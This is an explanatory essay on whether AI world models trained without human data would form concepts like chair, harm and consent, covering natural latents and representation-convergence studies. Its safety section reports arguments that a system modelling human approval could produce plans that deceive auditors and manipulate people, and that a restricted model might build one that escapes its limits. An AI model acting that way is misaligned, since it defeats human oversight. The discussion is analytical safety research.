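# Whether human-relative and value-laden concepts can emerge without observing humans

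## The question, and what it means to train a model without human data

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its environment will behave, whatever the system's goals are. The leading systems of 2026 build theirs largely from things that people wrote, labelled or filmed, so they learn human categories along with facts about the world. How many of those categories would a model form if its training data contained nothing from or about humans? This is partly a question about AI safety and partly one about the philosophy of concepts, and it has become more practical now that some researchers want to train powerful systems in roughly this way.

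Suppose a model has learned the physics of a world with no people in it, such as how blocks fall, how water runs and how heat spreads through metal. Its builders then show it a chair, an injury and a refusal. It predicts that the chair will stand, how much load the legs will bear and which way it will tip. But nothing in its training groups the chair with a beanbag and a bar stool rather than with a low bookshelf. The injury is a tear in soft tissue, and the model may predict where the tear will spread, but not that it is bad for anyone. In the refusal, one person says "no" and another lowers a hand. The model could track the sound waves and the movement of the arm without representing that one person has denied another permission.

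Chair is a human-relative concept, meaning that its boundary would move if humans were different and the rest of the physical world stayed the same. If people's knees bent the other way, different objects would be chairs. Harm and consent are also value-laden, because calling something harm is partly saying that it is bad, and saying that someone consented to something is partly saying that it is permitted. Whether a model has such concepts matters for safety because a system can pursue what humans want only if it represents what humans want, and people mostly describe their wants in words like comfort, harm and consent. Without those concepts, a model would seem to have no representation of human wants that its builders could make its goal.

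### Three senses of having a concept

A world model makes its predictions mostly by using latent variables, which are quantities it infers but never observes directly. For example, a model can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses. In the strict sense, a concept in a model is a latent variable, or a function of several, that the model uses to group cases and predict. People also say that a model "has" a concept when they mean something weaker, and a good deal of disagreement about alien or inhuman AI comes from switching between these senses.

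In the strict sense, the model already uses the concept. Temperature, the standard example, summarizes the motions of an enormous number of molecules in one number, so we should expect a model that predicts melting and boiling to have a variable that tracks it. The theory of natural latents aims to identify which variables any good predictor would arrive at. Researchers can test whether the model uses such a variable by changing it inside the model and checking whether the predictions about melting change to match.

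A model might instead lack a variable for the concept but be able to express it simply using variables it does have. For example, no physics model needs the human-relative category "things an adult can lift with one hand". But if a model tracks mass and size, a threshold on each approximates that category.

A model could express some concepts only at great length. For example, suppose a beach has a million stones, and a collector chose half of them by no rule, picked them up and put them back. The stones' physical properties would not separate the two groups, so the only way to specify "stones she picked up" would be to list them.

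A list is always available, for any finite set of objects. So the answer to "could this model express the concept at all?" is nearly always yes, and it tells us almost nothing. What varies is the cost, and the usual measure of cost is description length: the number of bits needed to specify a concept to a model, given what the model already represents. For a concept C and a model M,

L(C | M) = the length in bits of the shortest description that, read together with M's latent variables, sorts cases as C does.

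Picking one variable out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Setting a threshold to one part in 1,000 takes another 10. Specifying "liftable with one hand" therefore takes around 40 bits, plus a few for how the parts combine, while specifying the collector's stones takes close to a million.

Learning theory has a textbook result that turns bits into labelled examples. No more than 2ᵏ concepts can have descriptions exactly k bits long. Suppose the right concept is one of them, and a learner picks any description of that length that fits m randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will then misclassify no more than a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

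m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε and δ both at 1 percent, about 3,200 examples are enough for a 40-bit concept, and about 690,000 for a 10,000-bit one. These figures are upper limits for an idealised learner that can search every short description, which real neural networks do not do. Still, they show why the length of a concept's description matters. People could teach a finished model a concept with a short description in an afternoon, while one with a long description would need something like a second education.

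A concept's description length depends on the model. "Liftable" would need a much longer description in a system that represented only the colours of pixels, since someone would first have to specify mass and size. Description length also ignores running time. "Positions that Black wins with perfect play" takes one line to state to a program that has the rules of Go, but no computer could work through all the possibilities. And no general procedure finds the shortest description, so in practice researchers have only upper bounds, which are the lengths of the shortest descriptions found so far.

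Searching for short descriptions works on some physical data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a system without neural networks that searches for the programs that best compress a dataset. One version recovered known differential equations in physics and the life sciences from sparse, noisy measurements. But the search relies on pattern-matchers that encode what they call core knowledge. The system's human designers supplied that knowledge, so a learner can get human information from its design as well as from its data.

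### Four degrees of leaving humans out

Training a model without human data means training it on data that humans did not write or label and do not appear in. Actual and proposed training sets meet this definition to different degrees, so it helps to separate four cases.

The loosest version of training without human data drops human text and labels but keeps photographs that people took. These show kitchens and streets, and often people too, so they meet the definition only in part. Photographers also choose their subjects, center them in the frame and hold the camera near eye height. A model trained on such pictures is given thousands of images of chairs, upright and from the side a sitter would approach, even though it is never given the word "chair".

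Recordings of nature with no people or artefacts in view, such as footage from camera traps in a forest or sound from microphones on a reef, are a stricter kind of training data. They exclude chairs and other human-made objects but still include animals that bleed, heal, flee and fight, so the model is trained on plenty of examples of injury. The recording equipment also leaves a faint human trace in the data. Ordinary cameras record three colour channels because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and common image formats discard detail that human eyes tend to miss.

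Training on simulated physics also removes animals from the data, so nothing the model observes can be hurt, though objects can break. The model learns from equations and objects that programmers chose, and human influence remains in those choices. For example, a simulator full of rigid, hand-sized blocks under Earth's gravity reflects the scale at which people live.

Simulated worlds with artificial agents contain goals, which bare physics lacks, so the four cases do not form a simple order from more human to less. If agents compete for food or territory, representing each agent's goal helps a model predict its behavior, so the model might develop something like the concept of preference without observing humans. Humans still shape these worlds, because programmers wrote the agents' rewards or the process that produced them.

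None of the four eliminates the human contribution entirely. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) point out that even puzzle solving carries information about whoever designed the puzzles. But they expect the degree of human contribution to matter a great deal. They think an AI that learns in a program-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learns from human text and video.

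### The safety case

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argue in their essay that the field should put more work into systems that do not model people. By "human models" they mean mainly models of what people approve of, but also models of how people think and behave. Their first reason concerns audits. Suppose engineers have built a very capable system and want it to design the mass transit of a new city. They test it on invented city data, and the plans look excellent. How much should that reassure them?

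Let g be the chance that the system produces a plan that is good and looks good, and b the chance that it produces one that is bad and looks good. A plan that looks good is then good with probability g/(g + b). Knowledge of transport raises g. Knowledge of what impresses people can raise b too, if the system searches for plans that people will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant state this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A system that models humans has more mutual information with the human judgement meant to check it, so the check is less independent. They compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

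They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them. But they expect this selection, which acts only between versions of the system, to be much weaker than a search for approval inside the system.

Their other main reason is bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of a system's objective, a system trained on abstract puzzles would become bad at puzzles, while one trained on human preferences would pursue what people most dislike. Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI was fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and because raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write nothing else. The output stayed fluent, and the information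 about what people dislike made it worse than gibberish.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of people makes it easier to manipulate them, and that detailed simulations of people might suffer. They also mention that a system built to predict goal-directed beings might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this adds only a small risk.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) turns the idea into a concrete proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons only about those subjects. Hubinger hopes that such a model would be far less able to trick people and less prone to become an agent itself. He also warns that a model that considers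 only permitted topics might still design another model that considers forbidden ones.

These proposals restrict what a system models about humans, as well as its training data. A system that had the concept of a chair but no idea how a voter or an engineer would react to anything would be largely acceptable under either essay's proposal. Preference and consent are different because they concern what goes on in and between minds, so a system that represents them well has a human model to that extent. Leaving out human models therefore provides the safety benefit but also makes the system difficult to aim. Hubinger accepts that STEM AI, alone among his eleven proposals, could not help align later systems, because its safety depends on its not considering humans at all. STEM AI might then make powerful technology easier to build without making it safer. He suggests that work on whole-brain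 emulation, the copying of a brain into software, could reduce the problem, but doubts by how much.

Training without human data also makes a system less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify a valuable task completely without relying on a model of what people meant. The problem may be worse than they acknowledge, because any information about which behaviour people want is also information about people. A system with enough of it to be widely useful already has a fair model of them. Human supervision adds more such information if people grade a system's reasoning and not just its answers, since the grades reveal how the graders think. The restriction probably does the least harm in protein folding and materials design, where a measurement can settle whether an answer is right, but it would make a system nearly useless for sales work.

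### The capability case

Other researchers want to move away from human data because they think it holds AI back. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitation alone is unlikely to carry AI past human ability in many important fields. Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. They observe that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. They also think human raters limit what a system can learn, since it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose an agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions,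 perhaps with a world model that predicts those consequences.

Such an agent could still meet humans constantly. Silver and Sutton list exam results, "likes" and reports of pain among the signals it might learn from. They note in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. So learning from experience is not the same as training without human data. They also warn that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

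Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has stated a stricter aim. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describe "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system", and an agent that learns in a world built for that purpose. They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes the goal more loosely, as AI that will "not just repeat patterns from human data", which would leave room for some human data. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*.

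As evidence, Huang and Lin point to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go only by playing against itself. Dropping the human games raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. This is good evidence that human examples can be a handicap, but much weaker evidence about concepts. People had already supplied the board, the rules and the definition of winning, and Go has no chairs or injuries for a model to form concepts about. A "world built to teach" would raise the same doubt on a larger scale, since whoever builds it decides what there is to learn.

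The most capable AI systems are trained mostly on human-generated data, according to the essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (August 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* (February 2026) likewise contrasts Silver's plan with most current language models, which train mainly on internet text. Researchers therefore have no frontier model trained without human data in which to look for the concept of harm. The evidence comes from small or partial cases: game-playing programs, image models trained without captions, and agents in simulated worlds. Even AlphaProof, the mathematical system that Silver and Sutton offer as an early sign of the shift away from human data, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million of its own.

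## Concepts that the physical world supplies

Temperature should be useful to a model whether or not there are people in its world. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI safety researcher John Wentworth, extends this idea to many concepts. AISafety.info explains it as three claims. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that a short summary of a thing usually captures everything about it that matters far away. The second is that different minds converge on the same summaries because these are the most efficient way to represent what reaches them from a distance. The third is that the concepts people ordinarily use are approximately those summaries.

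Listing the position and velocity of every atom in a car wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful can summarize its effect on the road, such as those describing its shape and how fast it turns. "Far away" is relative. A point a few centimetres from a fly counts as far away from it, and a thing can also be far away if only a long chain of causes connects it to the observer.

The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. The world might have good summaries that every capable predictor finds, while some human concepts are not among them. Temperature tests the first two claims, and chairs and consent test the third. AISafety.info concedes that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, since researchers have so few kinds of mind to examine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, appears to accept it for some concepts and reject it for others.

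### When two models must share a variable

Good predictions do not guarantee shared concepts. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two theories can agree on every observation and still have entirely different inner workings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask under what conditions Alice can know in advance that one of her variables is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turn out to be.

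Take a sealed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the exact state of the molecules in a small region at the left end, and X₂ the same for a region at the right end. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the two regions if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature approximately does this. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can learn something about the right end by looking at the left, since fast molecules at one end make fast molecules at the other more likely. Once she knows the temperature, looking at the left end no longer helps.

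A variable is *redundant* across the regions if either region alone is enough to determine it:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Temperature comes very close to this as well. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy fixes the temperature to about five parts in a billion. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

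Variables that meet only one of the two conditions are easy to find. "The temperature, plus the position of one particular molecule at the left end" still mediates, but nobody could recover that molecule's position from the right end. "Whether the gas is above 20°C" is recoverable from either end, unless the temperature is extremely close to 20°C, but it does not mediate, because two regions at 80°C have more in common than being above 20°C.

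Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between the parts, and some other variable R is redundant across them, then R is a function of Λ. The proof is short when there are two parts. Because R is redundant, computing it from either part always gives the same answer. Once Λ is fixed, the parts are independent, so the two answers must be independent as well. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither of them varies, so each value of Λ allows only one value of R.

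Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, and in that case the errors add:

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε_med is the amount, in bits, by which Λ falls short of full mediation, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainties about R that remain after seeing each part.

A biased coin gives some idea of the sizes involved. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches and ε_med is zero. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same one. The exceptions occur when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in doubt over about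 6 percent of the range, around one half. There, the second batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The average over all biases is therefore about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so the bound is 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler version counts the larger error twice and gives 0.12 bits. Anyone whose model includes the coin's bias can therefore nearly always work out which side came up more often, even if the model has no variable for the majority.

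The second theorem answers Alice's question. Suppose that she and Bob agree about the observations, and that each of their latents mediates between the two parts. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the first theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself, the complete state of the left region, as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

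Two natural latents over the same parts therefore also determine each other. For example, Alice might use temperature in degrees and Bob its reciprocal, which physicists often find more convenient, and each could calculate the other's value from their own.

Not every part of the world has a natural latent. Two parts have an exact one only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the parts are otherwise independent. The heights of two neighbouring trees are correlated because the trees share soil, but the height of one tree is a poor guide to that soil. Either half of a large wood would be a much better guide. Wentworth and Lorell find the same with a die of unknown bias. Their bounds are weak if they treat 1,000 rolls as separate observations, and much stronger if they split the rolls into two batches of 500. So we should expect natural latents mostly among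 bulk properties, and quantities that persist while everything around them is scrambled.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about information, and it does not limit how long a description the function from Bob's latents to Alice's might need. If Bob's latent is X₁, he has temperature only in the weak sense that someone could compute it from what he stores. For temperature, the function is an average over molecules, which takes one line to describe. For another natural latent, the description might be very long.

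Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that Bob would store the temperature itself. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a predictor with limited bandwidth would tend to pass its information through something like it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that has to cope with losing some of its inputs would tend to track it. That seems right to me as a matter of engineering, but the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on this claim, and they prove a different one.

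The premise that matters most for human concepts is the agreement about observations. Alice and Bob must give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so the premise can hold for one subject and fail for another. For example, X₁ could be what a woman eats for breakfast in March and X₂ what she eats in April. Her tastes might be close to a natural latent between the two months, since either month reveals them and little else connects the months. Her husband and her grocer, if they predict her equally well, would then both have her tastes somewhere in their models. A model that has never observed a human does not predict her breakfasts as they do, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such a model might still have a variable that fits her tastes, perhaps because it learned how other creatures feed, but the theorem is consistent with either outcome.

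### Evidence from models of matter

Chemistry is a fair test of whether models converge on physical concepts, because many of its models learn from data that contain no people or prose. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many are interatomic potentials, networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the total energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Others take a molecule as a string of characters or a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The 59 also include variants of three general language models, which were trained on internet text and so provide no evidence about learning without human description.

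The researchers gave every model the same structures, 50,000 from most of their five datasets, and recorded the numbers in each model's last hidden layer. For each structure, they used these numbers to find its 25 nearest neighbours among the other structures in each model. They then scored each pair of models between 0 and 1 by how closely their sets of neighbours matched, with a random baseline for comparison.

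Models that read strings formed representations similar to those of models that read atomic positions, and the best of these pairs scored higher on similarity than any reported pairing of a language model with a vision model. For proteins, models of sequence and models of structure agreed nearly twice as strongly. On 1,000 inorganic materials, the smaller a model's error in predicting energy, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model. Networks that store a hundred or more numbers for each input used the equivalent of about five independent dimensions for small molecules and eight to ten for the other molecules and materials. We would expect such low numbers if a few summaries capture most of the important information about matter.

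The agreement depended on familiar inputs. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested large, complex molecules unlike most of the training data, nearly all the models predicted poorly, and their representations collapsed, retaining little information. The representations were still similar, because they all left out the same information. On these molecules the models clustered by architecture, whereas on familiar materials they had clustered by training data. So similarity between models is not enough to show that they have learned a real feature of the world. The result also loosely suggests that when a model trained on rocks and rivers is first given data from a kitchen, its representation could depend more on the network's architecture than on what is in the kitchen.

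Some of the agreement on familiar inputs may reflect the training data rather than the world. Two models of different designs trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than two models of the same design trained on different datasets. Many of the potentials share datasets, and people chose which crystals went into them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, raise further doubts. The protein models may agree partly because they place close evolutionary relatives together, which is easy to do from sequence alone. Nobody has checked the trend between accuracy and similarity against random pairings of inputs. In one family of language models, that correction turned a strong rise in similarity with size into a strong fall.

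In a smaller study, *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, Li and Walsh (2025) compared seven potentials by describing each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, which gave all seven a common set of coordinates. In those coordinates, every model reproduced much of the periodic table. The halogens, for example, formed a group, with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine in order along a smooth path. A network with random weights, used as a control, showed no chemical structure, so the grouping came from training. Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, presents this as a shared way of encoding atoms, which is true only at a coarse scale. The nearest neighbours of individual atoms mostly differed from model to model. Their overlap stayed below 0.38 for every pair of models, and fell almost to zero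 between the Orb models and those with rotational symmetry built in.

That last figure appears to contradict Edamadaka and colleagues, who found strong agreement between some Orb models and MACE, a family of models with the symmetry built in. Shi and colleagues note that one team averaged over all the atoms in a structure while the other compared single atoms, and that the teams also used different data and measures. The choice of measure also affects results in research on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the proposal that AI models converge on one statistical picture of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected earlier similarity scores for chance and found that agreement about near neighbours remained, while most of the apparent agreement about overall layout came from the width and depth of the networks. Shi and colleagues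 reply that the correction can remove a real trend, so it is still unclear whether models agree about overall layout.

Shared concepts don't require a similar layout. The theorem concerns translation, and two models could arrange their contents very differently while each remained a function of the other. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, tested translation directly on two potentials, using about 155,000 crystals. Once they had removed the effect of which element each atom was, the models shared only about a quarter of their nearest neighbours. They then fitted a linear map from one model's internal numbers to the other's, and found that a simple predictor trained on one model still worked on the other. For nine properties, on scales where 1 is perfect, the scores changed by no more than 0.05 in one direction.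 In the other direction, the scores for eight of the nine changed by no more than 0.06. The potentials had not been trained to predict five of these properties, including stiffness and the band gap that separates insulators from metals.

A linear map is about the simplest translation possible, so this is better evidence than any similarity score. But as Stepurko and Laulainen acknowledge, it shows that outsiders can read these properties from the models, not that the models use them. Stiffness and density were almost as readable from untrained networks with random weights, presumably because they can almost be read directly from the inputs. The band gap was much harder to read without training, so it is the better candidate for something the models learned.

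Evidence from physics outside chemistry supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, in *The Platonic Universe*, found that models' representations of galaxies generally grew more alike as the models grew larger. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many networks on problems in mechanics. On textbook problems, the networks settled on either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian description, two mathematical forms of the same theory, so Quine's worry was justified. When the researchers added less standard problems, only the Lagrangian form continued to work. More varied data narrowed the choice, but people had already limited the options by drawing on both forms when they designed the networks.

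### Shared world or similar minds?

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues instead that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are similar, and hardly at all because of a fact about the world. They would need similar senses, environments, pressures and constraints, and goals. If the hypothesis holds only for systems that match in all four respects, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

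He illustrates the last two conditions with a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel underneath it. At the end, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly from a table with a separate rule for every pixel. If the training process penalised long programs, it would probably produce one that distinguishes the top half from the bottom half and has one rule for each. The program's concepts therefore depend on the pressure it is under. They also depend on the scoring. Under the same pressure, a player that scored points for a white rim around a black four-by-four centre would have concepts for the rim and the centre instead of the halves.

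Wentworth answered each condition in the discussion beneath Harwood's essay. He grants the condition about environments. Harwood's example is a resident of North Sentinel Island who has never encountered a laptop and has no concept of one, and Wentworth agrees that such cases are no evidence either way. Elsewhere he gives the example of people who have never encountered snow. Because of their environment, they probably have no concept of it, but they are able to form one, since they would at once recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing if someone took them to a snowy place.

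The snow example supports Wentworth less than it seems to, because the newcomers have human eyes, human skin and a need to keep warm, just like the people who already have a word for snow. Harwood could therefore cite the same example. The evidence would be stronger if a machine with none of these traits picked out snow as readily. Such a machine probably would, because snow differs from rain and soil in density, temperature and the way it reflects light, but the machine might not pick out a chair as readily in a room full of other objects.

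Harwood compares a colour camera with a black-and-white one, which would never give its owner the concept of blue. Wentworth replies that different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they became capable enough. Telescopes and thermometers are good evidence for his view. They also show that forming such concepts can take a lot of work, since people lived with radio waves long before anyone detected them.

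Wentworth rejects the conditions about pressures and goals. He says that finding capable systems with different goals that fail to converge would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But he requires that the pressures reward fairly general abilities and that the system acquire them. A narrow system may use only some of the natural concepts in its environment, though he expects those concepts to come from a fixed, discrete set. This qualification makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can say that any systems that fail to converge lack the required abilities. Harwood similarly complained that people kept granting his examples of systems that did not converge without counting them as evidence.

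The most useful argument in Wentworth's reply is that a system must use the natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. It could reason correctly without any abstractions by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation. Bad abstractions would reduce the computation but lead to wrong answers. The program with a rule for each pixel fits this account, since a table of rules is practical for 36 pixels but not for 10²⁶ atoms.

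The two scoring rules are a harder case for him, but they are also unlike physics. Each game starts from a random board. If the pixels are independent, one part of the board carries no information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. All the structure comes from the scoring. Temperature is different because the parts of a gas are correlated regardless of anyone's purposes. Harwood's game is therefore a good model of concepts that come from a creature's purposes, but a poor model of concepts like temperature. One commenter added that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. But that requires observing the other player.

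For purely physical concepts, the evidence favours Wentworth on the main point. Networks with different designs, and in some cases different kinds of input, learn broadly similar representations of matter, and in the one direct test a linear map translated between them. Similarities in design cannot easily explain this, because networks with the same designs but random weights lack much of the structure. Harwood is right that the environment matters a great deal, as the collapse on unfamiliar molecules confirms, but Wentworth had already conceded that. His bolder claim, that goals and pressures make little difference among capable systems, has barely been tested. Nearly all the interatomic potentials learn to predict energies and forces, so their agreement cannot show what a system with other aims would have learned from the same atoms.

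## Ways in which a concept can depend on human beings

Temperature needs no people, and chairs seem to. The definition of a human-relative concept can serve as a test for such cases: imagine different people in an otherwise unchanged world, and see whether the concept's boundary moves. In symbols, let C(x, w, h) be the verdict, yes or no, on whether a thing x falls under concept C. Here h stands for the facts about human beings and w for all the other physical facts. The boundary moves if some change in the people, from h to h′, changes a verdict:

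C(x, w, h) ≠ C(x, w, h′) for at least one x.

The test is whether people, if they were different, would still group the same things together when using the concept for the same job, such as sorting things by how they look or by whether one can sit on them. A change in how common those things are doesn't count. If human nerves were duller, there would be less pain in the world, but that alone would not change which states count as pain. A change in what a word means doesn't count either. The Greek word *elektron* meant amber, and if physicists had kept that meaning, amber would not have become a particle.

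### Eight concepts under the test

Physicists with different eyes and hands would still arrive at the concept of an electron. They would need different instruments, but electrons would have the same charge and mass, and would still differ from everything else.

The concept of a tree is mostly independent of human beings, except at its boundary. Tall woody plants resemble one another because a trunk is a good way to lift leaves above neighbouring plants. But trees are not a single family (an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine), and the line between a tree and a shrub is partly a matter of height. Foresters often put it at about five metres. People thirty centimetres tall would probably put it lower and count a currant bush as a tree.

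Red depends on human senses, because its boundaries depend on the eye's three kinds of colour receptor. Each kind responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so the eye reduces any light to roughly three numbers, and very different lights can produce the same three. For example, a screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the result can look just like the nearly pure yellow of a sodium lamp. A model that works with whole spectra would be unlikely to group those two lights together, and people with a fourth kind of receptor might see them as different colours.

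The concept of a chair depends on human purposes as well as human bodies. People with bodies like ours who always rested by squatting would have little use for the concept, even though chairs would still hold them up. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a clearer example of dependence on purposes, the pawn in chess. Any bit of wood can serve as a pawn, and nobody would think to classify bits of wood as pawns without already having a game in mind.

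Money and marriage depend on social practice. If people no longer accepted shells as payment or recognized a couple's marriage, the shells would stop being money and the couple would stop being married, even if people's bodies, senses and most of their wants stayed the same.

The concept of pain is hard to classify. A dog's pain doesn't seem to depend on what humans are like, which suggests that the concept's boundary doesn't either. But people learn the concept from their own pain, and when they ask whether an octopus or a machine is in pain, they partly ask how closely its state resembles what they feel. People who were built differently might put the boundary elsewhere.

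"Easy to understand" is a reflective concept because it depends on the internals of the mind that uses it. A proof is easy for a reader if it takes that reader little effort, so a hard proof would become easy if the reader had ten times the working memory. A reflective concept is human-relative when a human uses it, but a machine could have its own version, and what that version covered would depend on the machine.

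### Response-dependence

Philosophers have studied the dependence of colour concepts on people in some detail. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, as Philip Pettit (2005) recounts in *Response-Dependence Theories*, for concepts that obey an equation of this sort:

x is red if and only if x would look red to normal people in normal conditions.

The equation has to be true a priori, meaning that anyone who grasps the concept could know it by reflection, without an experiment.

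A similar equation seems to hold for squares, which would look square to normal people in normal conditions. Crispin Wright's answer is that the order of explanation differs, because people's judgements about squares reflect a shape the object already has, while their judgements about red help to settle what counts as red. *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008), a survey of the debate, compares this with the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or they are pious because the gods love them.

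To tell which way an equation runs, one has to define "normal" without referring to correct judgment. If normal conditions are whatever conditions lead people to judge shapes correctly, the equation for squares is true by definition, so its truth doesn't show which way it runs. If normal conditions are instead good light and a clear view, and normal people are those with statistically typical eyesight, the equation for squares may still be true, but someone would have to check. Defenders of response-dependence think that the equation for red remains a priori under this kind of definition. The change-the-humans test is a rougher way to make the same distinction. If everyone's eyes stretched the world vertically, squares would look oblong but would still be square.

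Johnston and Pettit explain differently why the equation for red holds. On the theory that Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red. He raised a serious difficulty for it himself. People ordinarily say that a tomato looks red because it is red, and that explanation becomes empty if being red is just being disposed to look red. Pettit prefers to say that "red" names a physical property, perhaps a certain profile of reflected wavelengths, and that human responses explain only why the word names that property and not another. Speakers start from how things look. When they disagree, they discount the appearances that coloured lamps or tired eyes produce, until they agree on something objective.

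Whether redness is a property of surfaces or a disposition to affect people matters a good deal for the metaphysics of colour but hardly at all for a model that has never observed people. If Pettit is right that redness belongs to surfaces, the model can represent it, but it can also represent countless other reflectance profiles, and only human vision singles out this one. If redness is a disposition to affect people, then people are part of the property. Either way, the model lacks the same small amount of information about how human receptors respond and where people divide up the results. A peak and a width for each of the three receptor types come to six numbers, or about 60 bits at a precision of one part in 1,000, and a rough boundary for red might take a few hundred more.

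Money does not fit Johnston's equation. A ruby that nobody has ever dug up is red, because it would look red in good light. But shells are not money just because people would accept them under some conditions. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, argues that social concepts depend on what a group actually does:

x is money in a context if and only if the group in that context accepts x as money.

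Sometimes people accept a rule or an authority that then decides particular cases, as when players accept a referee who awards a goal. Concepts that depend on acceptance are unusually easy to change, since shells stop being money once enough people are persuaded to stop using them. Such concepts also leave less room for error. A whole community can be wrong about a colour in bad light, but it can hardly be wrong about what its money is if its members are right about one another's beliefs.

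### If everyone changed overnight

Hindriks adds that if people began to respond differently to colours, red things would still be red, but the people would have acquired a different concept. This is a problem for the test, because it suggests that the boundary of red never moves.

Yates imagines an operation that swaps everyone's sensations of red and green. Taken literally, the equation implies that grass would be red after the operation, although nothing in the grass had changed. Many philosophers would rather say that grass would still be green and merely look red. They can get that result by adding the word "actual", so that red things are those that would look red to people as they actually are. Yates accepts that the grass would turn red, but is less sure about the moral version, in which things are good if normal people would approve of them. Simon Blackburn objected that if everyone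 came to think cruelty to animals permissible, that would not make it permissible, and people would have become worse.

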